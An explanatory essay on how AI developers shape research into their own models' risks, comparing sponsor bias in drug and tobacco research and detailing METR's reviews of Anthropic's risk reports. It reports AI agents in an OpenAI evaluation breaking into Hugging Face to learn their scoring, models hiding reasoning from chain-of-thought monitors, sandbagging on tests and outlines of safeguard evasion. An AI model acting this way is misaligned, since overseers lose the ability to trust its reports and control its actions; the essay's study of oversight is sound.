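# Scientific oversight of risk research inside AI companies, and its limits

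## How a company controls research on its own risks

AI risk research is the study of the harm an AI system could cause, such as helping someone build a weapon or deceiving its users. For the most advanced systems, called frontier models, most of this work happens inside the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These companies have the model before anyone else, and they hold the records of how they trained it and how their own staff use it.

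*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, notes that most outside assessments rest on public information and publicly available products. When a developer gives outsiders more access, it typically does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The developer therefore produces, or at least filters, most of the evidence others could use to judge whether its model is safe to sell.

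### What the research consists of

A dangerous-ability test measures what a model could do if someone misused it. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, testers hide a piece of text on a protected computer and ask the model to break in and find it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises reviewers to ask whether such an exercise tests real hacking skill or only puzzle-solving.

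Behaviour tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Testers might give an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) a bookkeeping job, leave an administrator's password in a file the job does not require, and count how often the agent uses the password over a thousand runs. But a developer can train a model, on purpose or not, to do well on the test and nowhere else. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether developers have done this with the tests they report.

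In a safeguard test, testers try to get past the protections around a model. For example, a tester who is refused help making a chemical weapon might ask again using an unusual notation for the compound, or approach the subject gradually over a long conversation.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and cited a survey of its staff's use of the model as support. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and reviews developers' accounts of their risks, thought the survey results provided little evidence either way. It objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing, and its own earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

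Incident investigations start from harm or near-harm and work backwards. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. A US Senate subcommittee took up the incident in September and took evidence from METR's president, which METR published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Outside investigators depend heavily on the developer, which holds the logs. In July, METR also published an outline of the questions an outside investigation should answer and the access it might need.

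### Frameworks, safety cases and risk reports

Developers fit these studies into a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they will do at given thresholds. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also built on them. The frameworks typically work in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Staff first test whether a model has crossed an ability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

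A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of a claim (the Forum's example is "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development"), the evidence for it, the assumptions behind it and the conditions under which it holds. Common mistakes in safety cases are treating a failure to find danger as proof that there is none and citing only the favourable results.

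A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible". METR examined this claim in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The August 2026 edition was broader. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), describes a document that takes each type of risk in turn and covers abilities, behaviour, safeguards and the overall level of danger.

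Anthropic wrote private and public versions of the August report. Outside reviewers, who judge whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusions, may get to see the private version. Customers, investors, insurers and lawmakers see only the public one. Rival developers read it too. Cotra, who often talks to researchers at AI companies, reports that competitors learn about each other's work mainly through public documents, because private exchange between them is legally and socially awkward.

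### One study, six decisions

An employee of an AI developer might wonder whether a new, nearly finished model would help someone with no biology training grow a dangerous virus. The developer makes six decisions between that question and a published result.

A company chooses which questions the research on its own risks will address. "Could the model guide a novice through the whole process?" and "Does the model make a novice noticeably better at any one difficult step?" are both reasonable questions, but the first is much more likely to get a reassuring answer. Anthropic faced a similar choice in its February 2026 report on models that automate research and development. METR objected that the report's argument overlooked a model that speeds up AI research substantially before it can automate it fully. Outsiders sometimes choose the question. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March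 2026)*, METR chose to study the risk from AI agents that developers use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

The company chooses how to design a study of its model's risks. A written exam in virology is inexpensive, but a high score may reflect only general knowledge of microbiology. A better study might recruit 80 novices, give half of them the model and the other half an ordinary search engine, and ask experts to judge the laboratory protocol each novice writes. Someone still has to decide how many novices to recruit, how long they get and what counts as a workable protocol.

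The company chooses the model version and the data used in the research. Developers train their finished models to refuse dangerous requests, so a study of novices using a finished version will measure refusals more than the model's underlying knowledge. A version with little safety training gives a better measure of what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such a version may help outside testers, but says a representative version and existing documentation may be sufficient. The developer also keeps the transcripts, and outsiders see only the ones it shares.

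The developer also interprets the result. If 14 of the 40 novices with the model write a workable protocol, against 8 of the 40 without it, the difference is 15 percentage points (35% against 20%). Because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that the data leave open) runs from about −4 to +34 points. The developer can truthfully write that it found no statistically significant increase, even though the data are also compatible with the model more than doubling a novice's chances. With four times as many novices and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 5 to 25 points, and the developer's statement would be false. The choice to recruit 80 novices, which looked like a budget decision, therefore largely determined what the developer could report.

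Real disagreements over interpretation can be just as subtle. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report's August edition, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The developer decides whether to publish all of the research, a summary or nothing. When an outsider writes up the study, the contract may give the developer the right to redact non-public information. Anthropic had this right over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and used it to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and tell readers that important evidence was missing.

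The company also decides whom to hire and pay, including the experts who grade the protocols, the employees who run the study and any outside reviewer. Anthropic sets its own rules for choosing reviewers in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it created to help govern the company, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewer. The trust did not request one for the August report, as Mowshowitz points out, though METR reviewed one section of the report as part of a wider assessment.

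### Why developers keep control

Companies have some good reasons to withhold information about their risk research. In the imagined study, the protocols that the experts judged workable are close to recipes, and no sensible person would publish them. Details of a model's safeguards can help people get around them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this reason for withholding information, and adds that facts about computing power and training are commercially valuable to competitors.

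Sharing secrets with a trusted outsider is risky because the outsider becomes a target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May they probed its systems and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it classed both episodes as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

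Developers also point to limited time and skill. Repeating a large set of tests takes staff and computing power, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Few people understand both AI testing and a field such as biosecurity, and the developer's own teams know the system best. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny, concede that a sound finding can become misleading within days or weeks because the models keep changing. METR's review of the August report appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the period the report covered ended.

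These reasons do not all support control over the same things. Security and dangerous details are reasons to limit who handles a model and what is published, but not to let the developer choose the question or have the last word on what a 15-point gap means. Scarce expertise is a reason to involve the developer's staff, but not to leave everything to them. Claims about trade secrets are harder to check. Anthropic said its cuts to the October assessment removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be accurate, but an outside reader cannot tell whether a cut protects a technical lead or a reputation.

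### Why outsiders want it loosened

The plainest argument is commercial, since a developer earns money by releasing models and also decides how much caution is enough. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest. They describe pressure on safety teams to narrow a study's scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. They also warn of groupthink, in which members of a close team stop voicing doubts. These pressures can bias research even when nobody acts in bad faith. Each choice in the virus study was defensible, and a team that always chose the more reassuring option might never notice the pattern. Researchers have measured similar effects in company-sponsored science in other industries.

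The other argument rests on what outsiders do not know. Independent critics have the credibility that a company's own statements lack, but they usually don't have its inside knowledge. METR needed non-public material from Anthropic to judge even one section of the February report, according to its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic accepts much of this argument. It says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands, and it has begun to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. There is some evidence that access helps. British and American government testers have found safety problems in models before release, and developers then fixed them.

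Critics of developer control disagree about how much the public needs to see. Brundage and colleagues consider many details legitimately confidential, so they think the realistic aim is for a trustworthy expert to examine them and publish conclusions. Cotra wants as much of the underlying evidence as possible made public, so that other scientists can form their own view. The disagreement depends mainly on whether the science is settled enough for others to rely on an expert's verdict without seeing the evidence. Cotra thinks it is not, at least for the risk that people lose control of AI systems, because there is no agreed method for measuring that risk.

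### Judging evidence, checking rules, stopping a release

Scientific oversight means judging whether the evidence is sound, which is a separate question from whether the conclusion is true. In its review of the February report, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field of research. But it found that the evidence Anthropic presented was inadequate to establish this.

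A compliance inspector takes a rule or promise as given and checks whether the company kept it. If a framework called for a staff survey, a developer that ran a poor one would pass. Cotra doubts that this kind of checking can do much yet, because developers' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or refute. She thinks outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence instead.

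Outside reviewers do not have the power to stop a release. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, in part because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators, and Gyges replies that a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. This point about power is hard to dispute. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a similar arrangement with a consulting firm, states that Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models. A reviewer without authority can still get a document corrected. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text of the February report to address its criticisms, but Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 by the time METR published them.

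## Evidence that sponsors' control changes what research finds

The argument for outside scrutiny assumes that a company with a stake in the answer will tend to get the answer it wants. Researchers have tested this assumption most thoroughly in medicine. Drug companies pay for many clinical trials, governments and charities pay for others, and most published trials name their funder, so researchers can compare results by funder. Nobody has made this comparison for AI. The evidence on AI companies consists of publication counts, court filings and the accounts of people who quit, which are much harder to interpret.

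### Drug trials

In 2017 Lundh and four colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review from Cochrane, an international network that produces such reviews for medicine. A systematic review is an attempt to find and pool all the relevant studies on a question. They gathered 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

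The team expressed the differences as risk ratios, where 1 would mean that sponsored and independent studies favoured the product equally often. The ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) for results on whether the treatment worked and 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) for the studies' overall conclusions. So if 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured the product on each measure, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would favour it in their results and about 80 in their conclusions.

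In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias. Her team graded the evidence more modestly, as moderate quality for the results and low quality for the conclusions. Sponsored trials may also get better results partly because companies run their big trials on the drugs they expect to work, which is not bias. But this cannot explain the team's finding that sponsored studies were 17% less likely to draw conclusions that agreed with their own results (a ratio of 0.83, from 0.70 to 0.98), since even a company with a better drug has no reason to overstate what a trial found. That finding is the hardest to explain without bias, though only six papers made the comparison.

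The degree of control seems to matter too. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 279 of the 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 85 of the 106 that industry funded jointly with others (80%). Both figures are very high, probably because exciting results attract citations, and the difference could again reflect which drugs companies choose to fund alone.

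The medical evidence is strongest on whether a product works, but AI risk research is almost entirely about harms. The Cochrane review's estimate for harms is therefore the most relevant to AI, but it is also the least certain. Only four papers compared how sponsored and independent studies reported harms. The ratio was 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is consistent with both a large bias and none.

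### Why checks on study quality missed it

Lundh and colleagues compared company-sponsored and independent studies using the standard tools for rating a study's risk of bias. The two groups did about equally well on assigning patients to treatments at random, keeping staff from foreseeing the next assignment, limiting dropouts, and reporting all the outcomes rather than only some. The sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment).

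*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* reports the same pattern in published reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had results that favoured the drinks, compared with one of the 23 without industry funding. Most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias, so the industry-funded ones did not stand out for poor quality. Four industry-funded reviews are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

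Quality checks don't catch the problem because they begin after somebody has decided what to compare. Suppose a company tests its new painkiller against too low a dose of a rival's. The randomisation, blinding and statistics can all be flawless, and a doctor will still learn little about which pill to prescribe. Cochrane's reviewers say a sponsor can influence the outcome through the framing of the question, the design, conduct and analysis of the study, selective reporting, and "spin" in the conclusions.

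The imagined study of 80 novices and a dangerous virus has the same weakness. An honest team could run it well and still report no significant effect, because someone had decided not to pay for 320 novices. An inspector who checked only how the team ran the study would pass it. Making the protocol available may not be enough either. Among the much-cited trials, those with a full protocol available favoured the sponsor 90% of the time, compared with 84% for those without one. Only 50 trials lacked a protocol, so the difference means little, but there is no sign here that making the protocol available removes the tendency to favour the sponsor.

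### Choosing what to study

A sponsor can also benefit from funding good research on other questions. From the 1950s, American cigarette companies jointly funded university scientists, and much of that work dealt with heredity, viruses and other possible causes of cancer. The findings could be sound and still help the companies, because each additional possible cause made the case against smoking look less settled. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry but concedes that the comparison has limits, because some leaders of AI companies talk openly about the dangers of their technology. Even so, AI companies that sponsor research could, like the cigarette companies, mislead the public without anyone faking a result.

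In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues tried to measure what AI companies choose to study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six American universities. With the help of a language model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them by subject. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words such as "hospital", "phishing" and "persuasive", to find work on the dangers of AI products in everyday use. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

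The companies' papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. After credit for joint papers was divided, the companies had 1,527 papers and 119,845 citations, while the universities had more than twice as many papers. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the universities.

The companies' safety research mostly covered training models to behave as intended and testing them, usually before release. Only 4% of their papers touched on the high-stakes subjects in the keyword search, which included medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. Neither group had any papers on addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them, although families had already sued one chatbot company over teenagers who harmed themselves.

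The counts in Strauss and colleagues' study are weak evidence for their conclusion that business incentives increasingly shape the companies' priorities, though the conclusion may be true. The universities' share was only 6%, and nearly all of the gap between them and the companies comes from medicine and misinformation. The remaining topics make up about 3.5% of the companies' papers and 3.2% of the universities'. The companies published 24 papers on factual errors and faulty code, which are embarrassing for anyone selling a chatbot, while the universities published 28 from a much larger total. Something besides profit is keeping academics away from persuasion and addiction. One likely cause, which Strauss and colleagues also stress, is that the companies hold the records of how people use these products.

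The universities are an imperfect comparison group anyway. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of the AI faculty had worked for a big technology company or taken money from one. If industry influences both groups, comparing them will understate that influence.

Citation counts measure attention, which doesn't show whether a finding was right or whether the company influenced it. A researcher may cite a paper to build on it, to attack it or because everyone uses the model it describes. The collection also leaves out system cards, the documents published alongside new models in which developers report many of their risk tests, and it cannot include papers that a company never released.

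### Work that stayed inside

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper relied on seven current and former employees, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind placed a six-month embargo on strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. It never released some papers, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research, and acknowledged that its policy had changed.

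Holding back unfavourable comparisons is more serious than delaying a paper to protect a trade secret, which is ordinary business, because anyone who surveys the published comparisons will think better of Gemini than the full set of results would justify. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in DeepMind's published papers between 2023 and 2024, which is consistent with the report but also with DeepMind's shift from pure research towards building products. The policy may also have hurt the company. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind has been losing researchers to rivals, and that analysts at Zeki, which tracks such moves, think the tighter rules weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

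The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. Tom Cunningham, an economist there, left in September 2025 with a farewell message about the tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relies on reporting by WIRED, adds that at least one colleague had also left. Unnamed sources said the company had grown wary of publishing on job losses. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should still talk about hard subjects, but that as the company putting AI into the world it had to take responsibility for outcomes. He may have meant that OpenAI should fix problems as well as describe them, or this may have been a tactful way to justify publishing less about them. OpenAI denied suppressing anything and said it had expanded its economic research.

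Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, had left OpenAI a year earlier. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave "more freedom to publish" as one reason, though he still called the company an exciting place for many kinds of work. Cunningham has since joined METR, which is relevant when reading METR's criticisms of OpenAI.

The allegations against Meta are the most detailed, though they concern its social media and virtual reality products, not its AI models. In 2025 six current and former researchers gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, by one of these researchers (Sattizahn, 2025), describes a survey in which 44% of people using Meta's headsets reported some harm in the previous three weeks, from rudeness to sexual advances. Sattizahn says Meta insisted that he present this as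 an industry-wide problem, then cut questions about psychological harm from later research because the answers were too "risky" to know. PBS (2025) reports that he also told the Washington Post that a supervisor ordered the deletion of a recording in which a German teenager said strangers had propositioned him and a younger sibling through the headsets.

Meta called the allegations a "predetermined and false narrative", according to *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). It said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022, that its lawyers never edited results, and that privacy law requires it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn (2025) answers in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that the mother had consented, that the researchers collected nothing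 that could identify the younger child, and that lawyers edited nearly every report he published after 2021. The 180 studies do little to rebut the allegations, because the six never claimed that Meta did no research and had carried out many of those studies themselves. The dispute over the recording is harder to judge, because nobody outside the company can now listen to it.

In 2020, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happens when people give up Facebook or Instagram. Those who stayed off Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, reports that school districts suing Meta claim it then called off further work, arguing internally that hostile media coverage had tainted the findings. Staff privately assured Meta's head of public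 policy that the conclusions were valid. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. This objection has some merit, because people know when they have given up Facebook, and someone who has read that Facebook makes people miserable may well report feeling better without it. But that is a reason to design a better study, and the districts say Meta did not pursue one.

Lawsuits have also made it possible to compare what platforms know with what they publish. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design in Harm* summarises a comparison of Meta's and TikTok's internal documents with the risk assessments they publish under European law. The companies knew that often fewer than 2% of minors used safety tools such as screen-time limits. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not switch on an optional reminder to take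 a break. Such figures rarely appear in the public assessments. The plaintiffs' lawyers had an incentive to look for the worst documents, so these examples are not typical of everything the companies know. They are still a useful warning to readers of AI developers' risk reports, which can list a safeguard without giving the evidence on how well it works.

### Bad news that companies publish

Developers do publish unflattering findings about their own products. Strauss and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of people using its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and political influence campaigns, and its research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2026, four months after the reports about its economists, OpenAI published *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), which puts 18% of American jobs at relatively high short-term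 risk of automation and says another 24% may see declining employment. Richmond adds that these are not forecasts of job losses, and much of the analysis depends on ratings by OpenAI's own model. Even so, a company determined to keep quiet about jobs would not have published the paper.

This is good evidence that developers don't withhold every awkward finding. But it is little help in estimating how much they withhold, because readers see only what developers release.

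Some critics think the bad news is self-serving as well. Hiscott describes a cynical view that AI leaders stress or even exaggerate the risks so that regulators will treat them as the only people able to handle the problem. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering". The charge is not absurd, because a warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability. Self-interest would also explain why company researchers write so much about the dangers of models themselves and so little about the everyday harms of products on sale. But sincere worry about catastrophe would produce the same pattern, and Strauss and colleagues attribute it partly to that.

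If Anthropic was encouraging fear of its models as a commercial strategy, the strategy had a serious drawback, because fear can also lead a government to restrict them. In May 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted the full version to a small group. In June, days after it released two new models, the Trump administration ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals on national security grounds. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide, Sherwood News reported. The order reportedly came after Amazon's researchers found they could get past one model's safeguards, so Anthropic's warning may have contributed little to it.

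The charge points to a real difference from medicine, where everyone knows which result the sponsor of a drug trial wants. An AI developer may want a high score on a hacking test to impress customers and a low one to justify a release. Companies with similar products also behave differently. Anthropic's chief executive has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work, a subject on which OpenAI had reportedly grown cautious. A sceptical reader therefore cannot discount every reassuring result by a fixed amount, because the bias may be towards alarming results instead.

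### How much carries over, and what would help

According to *Epistemic Corruption*, researchers could measure the effect of sponsorship in medicine because most trials declare their funding and trials in the same area are often similar enough to pool. AI risk studies are harder to pool because the tests change with every generation of models. Outsiders can also rarely repeat a developer's study with the same access, so there is no large set of independent results to compare with developers' own. METR's reviews come closest, but there are only a few.

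The case for expecting bias in AI research therefore rests mostly on the similarity of the circumstances. In one respect AI looks worse, because outside researchers cannot obtain a developer's internal records the way a university hospital can obtain an approved drug and test it without the manufacturer's help. Some distortion can reasonably be expected under these conditions, but applying the figure of 1.27 to AI would be a mistake.

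The remedy depends on the stage of research at which the distortion enters. Hiscott mentions reports that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) and released a different one. The way to prevent this kind of biased result is to settle the model version, the measure and the sample size before anyone sees the data, as trial registration does in medicine. Others should then be allowed to reanalyse the data.

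Registering studies and publishing data would not correct a bias in topics, because a developer could do both for every study without ever asking whether its chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. Someone else needs to be able to investigate that question, with access to the relevant records and the money or legal authority to get an answer. Strauss and colleagues propose limited samples of usage data for academics, deeper access for accredited auditors and something close to subpoena power for regulators.

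Countering suppression requires a public record that a study began and researchers who are free to report how it ended. Exposing findings without other changes can lead companies to do less research. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found Meta liable for harm to young users. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) points out that the company's own research had become a liability. Sattizahn says Meta's lawyers tightened their control over research after an earlier leak, in 2021. If a company pays heavily for what its researchers found, while a rival that never did the research pays nothing, any competent lawyer will advise doing less research. That advice would change only if failing to do the research were expensive too.

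## Outside scientific review of a company's risk report

An outside reviewer of a risk report can catch mistakes, gaps in the argument and conclusions that go further than the results. But the reviewer starts after the developer has chosen the questions and run the studies, and so can do little about distortions introduced at those stages. The best-documented examples are three reviews that METR published between October 2025 and May 2026, all about Anthropic's reports. A separate team's 2026 review of a Google DeepMind safety case is a useful comparison because the team had very little help from the company.

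### How a review proceeds

METR and Anthropic treated the review process as a pilot and changed details from one review to the next, but the steps stayed much the same.

The developer begins by sharing private material with the reviewers. In 2025 a small team at METR received the full text of Anthropic's sabotage report, including the passages the company planned to remove from the public version. The team also received sample data from earlier behaviour tests and a draft critique by one of Anthropic's internal teams. At first it could not share the material with the rest of METR. It talked to Anthropic's staff in a joint chat channel. Anthropic asks its reviewers to comment on whether its redactions are appropriate.

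The reviewer then sends the company written questions. METR started the 2025 review with a checklist of assumptions and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. For example, it asked whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability, and whether Anthropic had ever seen the model deliberately do badly on a test.

Part of the checklist dealt with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers read this text for signs of bad intentions. If they also penalise suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to leave it out and behave just as badly. Anthropic first answered that it had applied negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is probably the best single piece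 of evidence that outside review works, because Anthropic seems not to have known about the problem until METR asked.

METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with what its employees believed. Anthropic put out an internal call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished the review, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview shows little more than that the method is workable. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. Given these limits, a developer willing to lie could probably get through this stage.

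The reviewer then lists its disagreements with the developer's report. Most items quote a sentence from the report and explain what is wrong with it. If the developer rewrites the sentence or sends more information, the reviewer may drop or downgrade the item. The reviewer also shares a full draft of the review, the developer usually revises its report, and the reviewer updates the review to match. Before publication, the developer checks the review for confidential information.

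This back-and-forth improves the developer's report, but it can hide how bad the first version was. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published review listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new, so more than half of the original 23 no longer appeared. A footnote gives the totals, but readers cannot see what most of the missing objections were. In both March and May 2026, METR published two reviews, one of the original report and one of the revised version, with a list of the differences. METR recommends that readers use the review of the original report.

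### Three tests and a scale of severity

METR picks out the main claims in a report and applies three tests to them. *Adequacy of information* is whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly, or has left ambiguities that it could easily clear up by sharing more. *Analytical rigour* is whether the reasoning supports the claim and the developer is only as confident as the evidence allows. *Agreement with the claim* is whether METR itself thinks there is strong evidence for it, in the report or elsewhere.

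A developer can explain its evidence clearly but reason badly from it, as when a company writes that its model is harmless because three engineers said so. The company's conclusion may still be right.

METR also grades each disagreement by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty about a claim but does not change the key conclusion. A critical issue probably would change it. METR recorded no critical issues in the three reviews.

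This record is less reassuring than it sounds, because the grade depends on whether the reviewer accepts the conclusion, and the reviewer may have reasons outside the report to accept it. In the May 2026 review, METR acknowledged that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers were not good enough. A developer can therefore avoid the worst grade with a very weak argument if the reviewer knows from other evidence that the conclusion is true.

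### The survey of 16 employees

That review covered the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) on models that automate research and development. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe was very low because its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate AI research. The company treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons development, because it was the field Anthropic understood best.

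To support the first step, Anthropic compared the model with an entry-level researcher. Its automated tests were no longer conclusive. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the highest possible level on most tasks in one set of research tasks. On another set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. So the company relied mainly on a survey of its own staff.

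In the survey, 16 technical employees judged whether three months of improvements to the software and tools around Opus 4.6 could turn it into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them "believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". They thought the model could not manage an ambiguous, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

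Anthropic's public report did not include the questionnaire, but METR saw the questions. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance of automation at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at zero. A 45% chance of automation is not a 45% chance of catastrophe, which would require more than a capable model. But Anthropic's case for low risk in this section of its report rested on the model's limited abilities, and an answer of "under 50%" is very weak evidence of those limits.

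Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Three thought a drop-in replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible, according to figures from Anthropic's system card that METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) quotes. Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to these five. It later explained that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

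That may well be what happened. But people can misread a question in either direction, and nobody asked the other 11 whether they had imagined a harder threshold than the one Anthropic meant. Following up only the worrying answers can make the result more reassuring but is unlikely to make it less so. METR added that employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey, though nothing in the summaries it received suggested strong pressure in this case. It graded the problem as minor, which seems lenient, since the follow-up reduced the number of worrying answers from 5 out of 16 to none.

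Anthropic could not properly claim that the number had fallen from five to zero. It told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, but "was clearly answering something different". METR proposed a more accurate summary, which said that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

METR also objected to the survey's wording, though it considered this minor as well. The title named the danger level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the most important question came under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could nudge employees towards a reassuring answer. METR was more worried about employees' ability to judge the model. It had learned from its own experiments with programmers that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work, and it feared they would be even worse at judging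 the limits of a model they had barely used.

Even a perfect survey would have left problems in the argument. METR's objection that research could speed up without full automation would still apply. For example, a model might run and analyse all the experiments while people only chose the research direction. Anthropic had also given no explicit argument that danger would appear in AI research earlier than in biology or hacking. METR thought the claim was probably true, but it lacked the expertise in those fields to investigate it in depth.

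METR summarised its verdict claim by claim. These are the grades from its updated review:

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
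| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agrees |
| Anthropic must write fuller reports if it becomes less sure of the model's limits | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agrees |

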